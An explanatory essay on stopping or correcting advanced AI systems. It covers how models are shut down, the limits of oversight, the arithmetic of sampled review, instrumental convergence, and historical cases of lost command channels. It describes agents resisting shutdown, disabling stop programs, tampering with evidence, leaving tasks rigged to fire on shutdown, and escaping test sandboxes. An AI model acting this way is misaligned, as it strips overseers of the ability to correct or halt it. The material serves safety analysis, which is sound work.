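# Could a superintelligent AI that can no longer be corrected be stopped?

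## What it means to update, correct or stop an AI system

People keep changing an AI system after releasing it. They retrain the model inside it, rewrite the software around it or give it new instructions, and if it misbehaves badly enough they can turn it off. This is mostly routine for the products in use today, because the developer is watching, can reach the computers and meets no opposition. Researchers have asked since at least 1960 what happens when one of those conditions fails. The question has become more pressing now that AI systems work for hours without a person approving each step. It is hardest to answer for a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one, so any answer has to come from theory and from experience with weaker machines.

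### How a large model runs

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that a developer sets by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the process. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, while tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights over weeks or months. In a further stage, called post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want.

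Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. A company can copy them like any other files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Running it means loading the weights into the memory of chips in a data centre and passing users' requests through them. A popular service needs many copies at once, often in several buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated that the largest AI data centre it knew of in mid-2026 had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. None of the copies is the original. Stopping one doesn't affect the others, and stopping all of them leaves the files in storage, so the company can start the model again.

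A model by itself only produces output. Developers combine it with other software to build a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, filters and web access. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a computer or the internet. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) argues that such systems can be stopped by halting the conventional software that carries out their actions. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Whatever the model outputs, the program's operator can halt it by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing the account or cutting the connection. This is the main reason present systems are easier to stop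 than their fluency might suggest, but it holds only as long as people control the program and its permissions.

### Updates and the several kinds of stop

An update is a change that people make to a system's weights, software or instructions. Rewriting the instructions is the smallest change, while fine-tuning, a further round of training, alters the weights. The update channel consists of the connection, the credentials and the software used to deliver and install an update. When a company hosts its own model, the channel is short because staff replace files on machines they already run. Updating a vehicle or a satellite requires a longer channel, any part of which can fail.

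An AI system can be stopped to different extents. The smallest step is ending a task. The next is removing an agent's access to accounts and services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and every permission attached to it. An organisation that revokes an agent's session without de-provisioning the agent may leave it able to regain access.

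A developer can also cut off access to a whole model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to abruptly disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality; it redeployed Fable 5 globally on July 1. A central provider can therefore close off a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Anthropic had only cut off access, which it could restore because it still had the weights.

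Strictly, shutting down an AI system means ending every running copy of it. A company that keeps its weights private may be able to list all the copies, but some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and then nobody has a complete list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of published models as spreading internationally and irreversibly, and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

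Even a complete list of an agent's copies would not cover everything the agent has started. It may have handed work to another agent, scheduled an action for next week or launched a program that runs without it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops. Stopping the agent would trigger the task, so whoever stops it has to disable the task first. The paper proposes keeping a protected record of everything each agent starts or delegates, which a shutdown controller would use to cancel tasks and withdraw permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for credentials, in which revoking one also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of an agent's sub-agents. Both schemes require records set up in advance, and neither can stop activity that has already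 left the operator's control.

### Oversight, control and delegation

Oversight, in the broad sense, means that people, or tools reporting to them, observe what a system does and can step in. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides this into control and a narrower sense of oversight. Control is operational and acts before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Examples are a software rule that forbids certain actions and a requirement that a person approve a decision before it takes effect. Oversight in the narrower sense belongs to management and policy, or comes after the event. It involves detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid more. An alarm that alerts an engineer to odd behaviour is oversight, but it cannot prevent a failure unless the engineer also has some control over the system.

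Human supervision is limited by people's speed and attention. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection stroke by stroke, so engineers fix its limits in advance. That works because they understand the whole system and the situations it will meet, which is seldom true of a general-purpose AI system. A bank can tolerate catching some frauds late because it can reverse the payment. But a human supervisor offers little protection when harm happens faster than a person can understand and react, or when it cannot be undone. Manheim and Homewood also note that supervisors can suffer alert fatigue, get bored and lose skill.

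Delegation is giving a machine work to finish without approval of each step. Nobody checks every step, which saves time but also produces oversight lapses, periods when a system acts and nobody able to step in is watching or responding. A lapse can occur without negligence. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over and awaits instructions when it is in trouble. This is a sensible safety measure, but the designers assumed that somebody would be there to notice. If the owner later uses the car for deliveries with no one inside, that assumption fails even though the car has not changed. A lapse can also occur when someone is present. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system.

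A system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without interfering. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the idea formal criteria in 2015. Corrigibility doesn't help if the command never reaches the system, and it also requires some check on who is giving the command. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger adopted the owner's display name and gave orders to an agent, which obeyed by erasing its files, handing over its administrator rights and switching itself off.

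### Why a system might avoid shutdown

The usual reason for expecting an AI to resist shutdown is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful, including resources, knowledge and continued operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad lays out the inference step by step: for a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of success by preserving itself, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore to avoid shutdown, which would end them. The argument does not assume that the AI is hostile to people or fears death.

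Sceptics reply that the inference assumes a certain kind of agent, which Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, identifies as a utility maximiser. Such an agent always takes the action that scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, so it has a reason to seize every opportunity to raise the score. But exact maximisation is computationally infeasible, so every real machine falls short of it, some by a long way. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It tidies reliably but doesn't search for new ways to keep the house tidy, so it would have no tendency to discover that disabling its off switch is one. Thorstad adds that even a maximiser may have several goals. If one of them is to respect human wishes, staying switched on can advance another goal at the expense of that one.

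In reply to a related critique by the philosopher Gallow, *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the narrower claim that any goal that takes time to reach suffers if the agent stops too early, whichever goals turn out to be common. That seems right, but whether the agent would act to avoid shutdown depends on what else training has put into it. Grace, writing before agents became common products, expected buyers to favour systems just goal-directed enough to be useful without alarming side effects. Today's agents pursue goals through long chains of steps, which moves them some way towards the kind of machine the argument needs, but giving a model tools such as a web browser does not make it a utility maximiser. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to test for resistance to shutdown, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much there will be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of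 Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly rates such scenarios as only weakly plausible on present evidence and recommends continued monitoring.

### Three ways correction fails

The update channel can break by accident. If a receiver fails, a credential expires or the installing software crashes, a machine that would have accepted an update never installs it and keeps following its last instructions. Because the machine isn't resisting, people can try one fix after another, and a failed attempt doesn't help it block the next.

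Perez observes that a sufficiently capable AI agent, unlike a train, which resists stopping only through momentum, can work out how people intend to stop it and act to prevent them. It might disable a shutdown program or tamper with the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it. Perez takes the escape of OpenAI's test agents onto the open internet in July 2026 as a sign that such behaviour is no longer confined to the laboratory.

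A stop can also fail because nobody notices the problem or acts on it, even though the channel works and the machine would comply. An agent may drift from its task in small steps, none of which looks alarming. People also fail to use a stop within reach. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator caught a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Trained professionals also fail to act. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon every one.

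The failures can overlap, since a resisting system may break the channel itself or wait until nobody is looking, but it is useful to separate them because they call for different remedies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly divides loss of control into accidental and adversarial. The accidental category also includes groups of systems that interact too fast for people to follow. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Because an adversary adapts to each measure, he recommends planning a series of escalating ones.

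The cases that follow, from satellites to language models, can be compared by whether the channel for correction broke, whether the system resisted, whether anybody noticed and acted, and what finally stopped the machine. People who can no longer correct a system may still be able to stop it by cutting its power or closing the accounts it uses. The question is whether such means remain once correction has failed, and whether they still work against a system more capable than the people using them.

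Existing machines can provide evidence about how to stop an AI system. Whether the same methods would stop a superintelligent one has to be inferred, because a method that works on a machine with no plans of its own may fail against one that anticipates it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible, since even a superintelligence would depend on data centres, networks and electric power. That dependence would help only if people could still reach this infrastructure and were willing to go without it.

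## Wiener and Samuel in 1960: delegating work to machines faster than their supervisors

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about machines that learn. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The journal *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener argued that machines can produce things people have not put into them, and that people cannot always interfere with a machine or change its policy when they like. He based both claims, which contradicted widely held views, largely on how fast machines work.

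### Why the purpose has to be right at the start

Wiener observed that machines act far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, without needing to be more intelligent. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but their criticism comes too late if understanding takes longer than the task. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before having time to brake.

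A machine that learns is even harder to supervise. Wiener described checkers programs that scored each possible move on factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, each with a numerical weight. From time to time such a program stopped playing and worked out which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but could no longer follow the reasons for many of the moves, or foresee their unwanted effects in time to step in.

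A working off switch is therefore not enough, because the supervisor also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he gets no information about his body's position. When a machine handles data faster than its supervisors can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner can stop production at any time, but he may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

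If a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene and the result is irreversible, the only safeguard left is the purpose people gave it beforehand. Wiener concluded that people must make certain that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He was thinking partly of nuclear war. No machine could learn to fight one from experience, so its builders would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

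Wiener's argument is that work is dangerous to delegate when it is both fast and irreversible. It gives no reason to avoid delegation in general, because a mistaken purpose is usually tolerable when people can pause the machine and repair the damage. The only method he offered for checking a purpose in advance was to use one's imagination to the full.

Wiener also saw a conflict between competence and obedience, which he illustrated with slavery. He granted that slavery is wrong because it is cruel, but argued that it is also self-contradictory, because a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and completely subservient. He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. This could have happened without a revolt. The Roman may simply have followed advice that was better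 than his own ideas, and people could come to defer to a capable machine in the same way. The comparison gives weaker support to the idea that a machine's aims would differ from its owner's, because an enslaved person had wishes of his own before anyone gave him orders, whereas a machine's aims come from how people built and trained it.

Alan Turing had mentioned the off switch in a BBC radio talk in 1951. Even if people could keep machines subservient, he said, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing was making a point about human pride and did not examine whether the method would work. By Wiener's argument, the method is difficult because a supervisor has to recognise a strategic moment before it has passed. Turning off the power also becomes disruptive once people depend on the machine.

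### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote, as reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have were specified in advance by the programmer, or follow from those intentions by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed, and that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. IBM had a commercial interest in this view, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper page from the same year on which the company's experts offer similar reassurance.

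Samuel was right that there is no magic. A language model's output depends on its weights, its input and some randomness, and the model runs only on hardware that somebody supplies. But his claim that the programmer specifies a machine's intentions in advance no longer holds. Developers choose the training data, the method and the rewards, but the weights come from training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Developers therefore put a great deal into a model without knowing it. Samuel didn't write his own program's final weights either, only the procedure for finding them. Unlike the developer of a large model, however, he had chosen a short list of factors to which the weights applied, and he could read the result.

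Agents receive a goal and work out the steps themselves, so the idea that a machine must wait to be told how to proceed does not hold for them. Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for subsidiary intentions, because instrumental convergence is a claim about such intentions. Russell's coffee-fetching robot needs no will of its own to avoid its off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A machine can therefore derive an aim from its programmer's instructions that the programmer would have forbidden.

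Samuel's exception for infrequent malfunctions covers more mistakes as machines get faster. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour makes eight mistakes in a working day. Even if all of Samuel's premises held, the bottle factory would still ruin its owner, because it does only what the owner programmed it to do.

Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, and described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as an almost paranoid obsession. In Samuel's view, Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. That was a fair judgement of the computers of 1981, which, as Samuel noted, people mainly used to store and process information. He also quoted the Wiener of 1952, who had thought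 that machines had no will of their own and endangered people only by embodying human stupidity. This is close to what Samuel argued in 1960, and it is compatible with most of Wiener's 1960 article, where the harm usually begins with a person's badly chosen instruction.

### What each check costs

People delegate work to save time, and each check uses up some of the time saved. A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person reviews its work every eight hours. Up to 8,000 actions then precede a review. The reviewer examines one action in 100, chosen at random, and always recognises a bad one. Each bad action has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so if there are *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

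1 − 0.99^*k*

The reviewer's chance of seeing at least one bad action is about 10% if the agent takes ten and about 63% if it takes a hundred. The reviewer will therefore probably notice an agent that misbehaves often, but will usually miss one that misbehaves ten times in a shift. Ten actions can be enough to empty an account or erase a company's records.

If each examination takes a minute, the sample of 80 takes an hour and twenty minutes. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions, the reviewer would need to examine about 26% of the agent's actions, or roughly 2,070. That would take more than 34 hours for eight hours of agent activity. If there were only one bad action, the reviewer would need to examine 95% of the total to have the same chance of catching it. Approving each action before it takes effect would prevent harm instead of discovering it later, but at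 one approval a minute, the agent would slow from 1,000 actions an hour to 60.

Reviewing more often shortens the delay before someone looks. If the reviewer examines 1% of the actions every hour instead of every eight hours, the total work and the chance of catching something by the end of the shift stay the same. But at most 1,000 actions now pass before someone looks, which matters a great deal if the damage can still be reversed at that point.

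A sensible supervisor would also choose what to check by risk. The agent might read files freely but need permission to delete them, spend money or publish anything. If five actions an hour need permission, the supervisor spends five minutes an hour checking them. This is probably the best compromise available, but somebody has to list the dangerous kinds of action in advance, which is a smaller version of Wiener's demand to get the purpose right before the start. The list also misses harm that builds up through steps that each look harmless. Researchers have since modelled the choice as an "oversight game", in which the machine either acts or asks and the person either trusts it or checks.

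Wiener did not expect machines to relieve people of this effort. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, which The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he warned that the future would be no "comfortable hammock" and that help from machines would demand the utmost honesty and intelligence from people.

### Supervisors who lose the skill to take over

The calculation above assumed a reviewer who never misses a bad action. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes such a reviewer hard to find. In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill, and they have to take over when something is wrong and the work is harder than usual. They also need time to work out the state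 of the process before they can act sensibly. Operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s in which even motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She added that if designers use a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person supervising it has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

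Later experiments support her on both points. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a reviewer of the agent's work also missed 30% of the bad actions in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions would drop from about 10% to 7%, and the chance of catching at least one of a hundred would drop from 63% to about 50%. Ten bad actions among 8,000 are much rarer than one in a hundred, so in that case the reviewer may miss more than 30%.

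Evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the tool, so something else may explain part of the fall. But Bainbridge would have predicted such a fall, and it appeared within months.

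An obvious response is to have a second AI model do the monitoring. It can read all 8,000 actions and is likely to be far better than a tired person at catching routine errors. The human supervisor then has to judge whether the monitor works, and gets little practice in responding to alarms if the monitor rarely raises one.

### How much work people can now hand over

The usual measure of how much work an AI agent can complete is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time *t* that a person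 needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results as of November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

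A horizon of 27 hours measures how hard a task is by the time a person would need, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish 27 hours of human work in less than five and a half hours, and a supervisor who checked every eight hours would find it already done.

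The horizon also doesn't show that an agent is reliable. By definition, the agent fails at half the tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which ones. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent accepts correction.

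Statisticians and commentators have questioned the precision of the numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the estimates came from only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR has since added longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that plausible errors could change the horizons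 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Performance in ordinary work is a larger uncertainty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

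These results make it unlikely that agents can reliably do a skilled person's job for several days without help. They are less reassuring about oversight, because an agent that is weaker at messy work needs more checking, and software can do the least checking on that kind of work. For example, METR's agents could in theory finish the roughly 1,000 runs of an evaluation in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR must also repair broken tasks, restart failed runs and look for reward hacks, in which a model obtains a high score without doing the task as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them.

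## Machines that stopped taking commands by accident

A supervisor can notice a fault in time and know exactly what to change but be unable to do it, because every correction has to pass through the update channel. A faulty update, lost credentials or damaged hardware can break this channel, and a repair can't then be sent through it. The machine may keep working, since the parts that do its job are often separate from the parts that receive commands. People are left with options outside the channel, such as cutting the power, going to the machine or waiting for it to run down.

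This argument does not require the machine to be intelligent, so it can be tested against the records of simpler machines. Spacecraft are the hardest cases because nobody can go to them.

### Viking Lander 1

NASA's Viking Lander 1 touched down on Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission, and six years later it was still sending weather data and pictures. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the operators' account of how they lost contact with it. One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed. The other worked only through an antenna that a stored program kept aimed at Earth, so commands to the lander and data from it both depended on that program.

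The batteries were also wearing out, and on November 19, 1982, engineers sent new instructions for charging them. The lander did not respond. The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, but a week later they discovered that they had written the battery instructions over the antenna's aiming data in the computer's memory. The antenna was now following a course derived from battery settings and would point at Earth only by chance.

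The engineers worked out where the antenna was probably pointing and calculated that a strong signal could get through even if the antenna was off target. But sending commands from Earth had also become harder. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, had retired the computers that once sent Viking's commands automatically. Station staff now had to enter commands by hand, which took two minutes each, and could enter no more than 24 at a time. Three early attempts were useless because someone had left out a required sequence of bits. In February 1983, new software automated the work and sent 312 commands in one session. Again there was no reply, and the project gave up in March.

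The lander even had a safeguard for lost contact. In January 1982 engineers had installed a timer that would make it call Earth if about eight weeks passed without a command. They were preparing for the failure of the last receiver, but the timer's call relied on the same antenna as everything else. They listened for the call in February 1983 and heard nothing. In April, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced one more listening session for May 5. The lander may have been transmitting in the wrong direction, or it may have been dead. Its operators had expected the mission to last until 1994, so they probably lost about 12 years of observations because of a single misplaced command.

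### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15, a communications satellite that carried television channels to North America, kept working after its operator, Intelsat, lost command of it. Intelsat's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2010, dates the failure to April 5. Intelsat moved its customers to a spare satellite. Galaxy 15 could no longer receive commands to hold its position, so it drifted east along the orbit that such satellites share, still broadcasting on frequencies that nearby satellites used.

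Intelsat blamed a static discharge for upsetting Galaxy 15's software. The Space Review reported that the company sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success, and that a strong signal intended to force a shutdown also failed. Intelsat then had to wait for the satellite to lose power. Reaction wheels, which spin to absorb unwanted rotation, kept Galaxy 15 pointed correctly. Controllers normally order manoeuvres to remove the momentum the wheels build up. Without those orders, the wheels would eventually reach their limit and the satellite would lose its orientation, turning its solar panels away from the sun and draining its batteries. The engineers expected the loss of power to restart the unit that received commands.

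Intelsat was right about the mechanism but too optimistic about the date. *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis* (Hall, 2011) records that Intelsat first predicted the loss of orientation for late August or early September, and later for between November 28 and December 29. The wheels reached their limit on December 17, and the transmitters soon lost power. The batteries took six more days to drain, probably because the satellite steadied itself for half of each day and partly recharged them. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* reports that the command unit reset as designed on December 23, and the satellite soon began accepting commands. Intelsat had been unable to command it for 262 days.

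The satellite did little harm. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, reports that Intelsat and other operators managed 15 close passes with hardly any effect on service. Intelsat put its cost at perhaps less than $1 million, according to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*. The US Federal Aviation Administration lost a navigation service for aircraft over Alaska, and the Secure World Foundation (2011) noted a brief interruption to a weather data feed on December 6. The operators could prepare for each pass because the satellite's path was predictable. Hall shows that its measured positions matched a calculation of free drift.

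### Parity and CrowdStrike

In 2017 a similar failure affected software whose code anyone could read. Parity Technologies made wallets that held ether, the Ethereum network's currency, and required several people to approve a payment. The wallets were smart contracts, which are programs stored on a ledger shared by many computers. *Smart contracts vulnerabilities* explains that developers can hardly update such programs after releasing them. Each wallet relied on one shared library for the instructions that moved money.

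Parity had released this library in July 2017, just after thieves used a flaw in the earlier version to steal $32 million of ether. Sophos quotes the company as explaining that it had changed as little as possible of the original code, which experts had audited. The library was therefore still built like a wallet. It needed an owner, but nobody had registered as one, and it contained a self-destruct function meant for retiring old wallets. In November a user called devops199 registered as its owner and triggered the function. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, someone had pointed out the danger in August and recommended that Parity run the registration step itself.

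The wallets still held their money but no longer had any instructions for sending it. The accident froze about 500,000 ether, then worth some $150 million. Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports that 587 users were affected and that the company was drafting changes to Ethereum's rules that might release the funds. Such a change could work from outside the wallets, but only if the people who run the network adopted it.

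The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, began with a routine update. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, regularly receives files that help it recognise new kinds of attack. The Hacker News (2024) traces the failure mainly to a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the program handled. One new file exposed the mismatch, and the program tried to read memory beyond its limits. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole operating system on millions of computers. Computers that crashed each time they started could not reliably download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

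These cases support most of the argument. The channel broke in four different ways, and the operators never restored it by sending a repair through it. They recovered when they had another way to reach the machine. CrowdStrike's customers had physical access to their computers, but Viking's engineers had none to a lander on Mars. The cases give less support to the idea that the machine keeps working. The CrowdStrike computers crashed, Parity's library was destroyed and contact with Viking was lost, so only Galaxy 15 demonstrably kept doing its job. It became a nuisance because its situation had changed but its instructions had not, much as in Wiener's bottle factory.

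Most present AI systems, like the CrowdStrike computers, run in buildings that staff can enter, so an accident alone is unlikely to leave people permanently unable to correct a model in a data centre. That could more easily happen with an AI system aboard a spacecraft, or with one that runs on a ledger like Ethereum's.

### How engineers prepare for a lost channel

The simplest precaution is a watchdog timer, a counter that a machine's software must reset at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the counter runs out and the machine restarts. But a basic watchdog only checks that the software is running. A machine that stops responding to commands but keeps performing most of its functions, as Galaxy 15 did, could pass that check indefinitely.

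A command-loss timer measures the time since the last valid command. When it expires, the machine treats the channel as broken and follows a stored plan, such as switching to another receiver or turning off its transmitters. Viking had a timer of this kind. After the 2010 failure, Intelsat and the satellite's manufacturer wrote software to shut off the broadcasting equipment after 21 days without commands. According to Clark, Intelsat sent it to Galaxy 15's sister satellites in October 2010, while Galaxy 15 itself was still not responding to commands.

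The precaution proved useful when Galaxy 15 stopped responding again on August 10, 2022. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat turns off broadcast payload for wayward Galaxy 15 satellite* reports that the company briefly regained control on August 14, lost it again the next day and turned off the broadcasting equipment on August 31. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributes the shutdown to the timer. Either way, the broadcasts ended after three weeks instead of more than eight months. But the satellite kept drifting, and other operators still had to coordinate to avoid a collision.

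Such a timer has to be long enough to allow for ordinary gaps in contact, but whatever the machine does before the timer expires goes uncorrected. In the summer of 1981 Viking's operators gave up four roughly weekly contacts in a row because the Voyager mission needed the antennas. A timer set to three missed contacts would have expired while the receiver still worked, and the one they installed the following January waited for eight. An AI agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take 504,000 in 21 days, so its timer would have to be much shorter. This is feasible because an operator on Earth can easily send a signal every few minutes. Some researchers propose applying the same principle to AI chips, which would stop unless someone renewed their permission to run.

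Engineers can also keep an older version of the software in memory that updates cannot overwrite, and have the machine return to it when a new version fails. A computer that went back to its previous Falcon file after two failed starts could have recovered from CrowdStrike's update without a technician. Many spacecraft have a related protection called safe mode, a minimal set of instructions for staying powered and in contact. JPL's *Magellan Command Error Cause Lost of Four Mapping Orbits* describes safe mode working on a probe at Venus. Controllers had transmitted command files too close together, so the probe's computer turned off the radar and pointed the main antenna at Earth. The mission lost four orbits of mapping but never lost contact.

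A second channel helps to the extent that it is independent of the first. The Viking lander began with two receivers, but after one failed, every route to it passed through the same antenna. Advanced Television's *Intelsat's Galaxy 15 goes rogue* reports that Intelsat's brief success in 2022 came through an alternative path. The earlier repairs had included changes to the emergency command channel, according to Lung's *Static Blamed for Galaxy 15 Computer Malfunction*. Each extra channel is also another way in for an intruder. The makers of Parity's library had left its ownership function open and had not yet used it themselves when a stranger did.

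If all of these fail, engineers count on the machine to run down. NASA's rules required a spacecraft's transmitter to have an off command, and Viking's automatic transmissions needed a waiver because a lander with no working receiver could not receive that command. The engineers argued that the program would switch the transmitter off in 1996, and that if it didn't, the lander's nuclear power source would be too weak by then to run the transmitter. Controllers acted sooner with the Viking 1 orbiter, which was running out of the gas that kept it correctly pointed. In August 1980 they ordered its transmitters off while it could still respond to commands.

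### What superintelligence would change

Waiting worked for Galaxy 15 because the satellite could not shed the momentum building up in its wheels, or recharge its batteries once it lost the sun. A superintelligence might secure its own electricity, cooling and replacement parts, by paying contractors or by operating machinery. It would then not run down, and each month of waiting might leave it better supplied. People would have to stop it from outside while they still controlled some of what it needed.

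Greater ability could also make an accident easier to repair. Viking's computer followed absurd aiming data because it could not detect the error. A superintelligence in the same position could notice that commands had stopped, work out why and search for Earth. It would have to be disposed to stay correctable, and researchers have proposed requiring an AI to repair its own safety measures for this reason. But the update that broke the channel might also have damaged that disposition. Fine-tuning can alter a model's dispositions along with its skills, so a bad update could have unexpected side effects, just as Viking's new battery settings moved its antenna.

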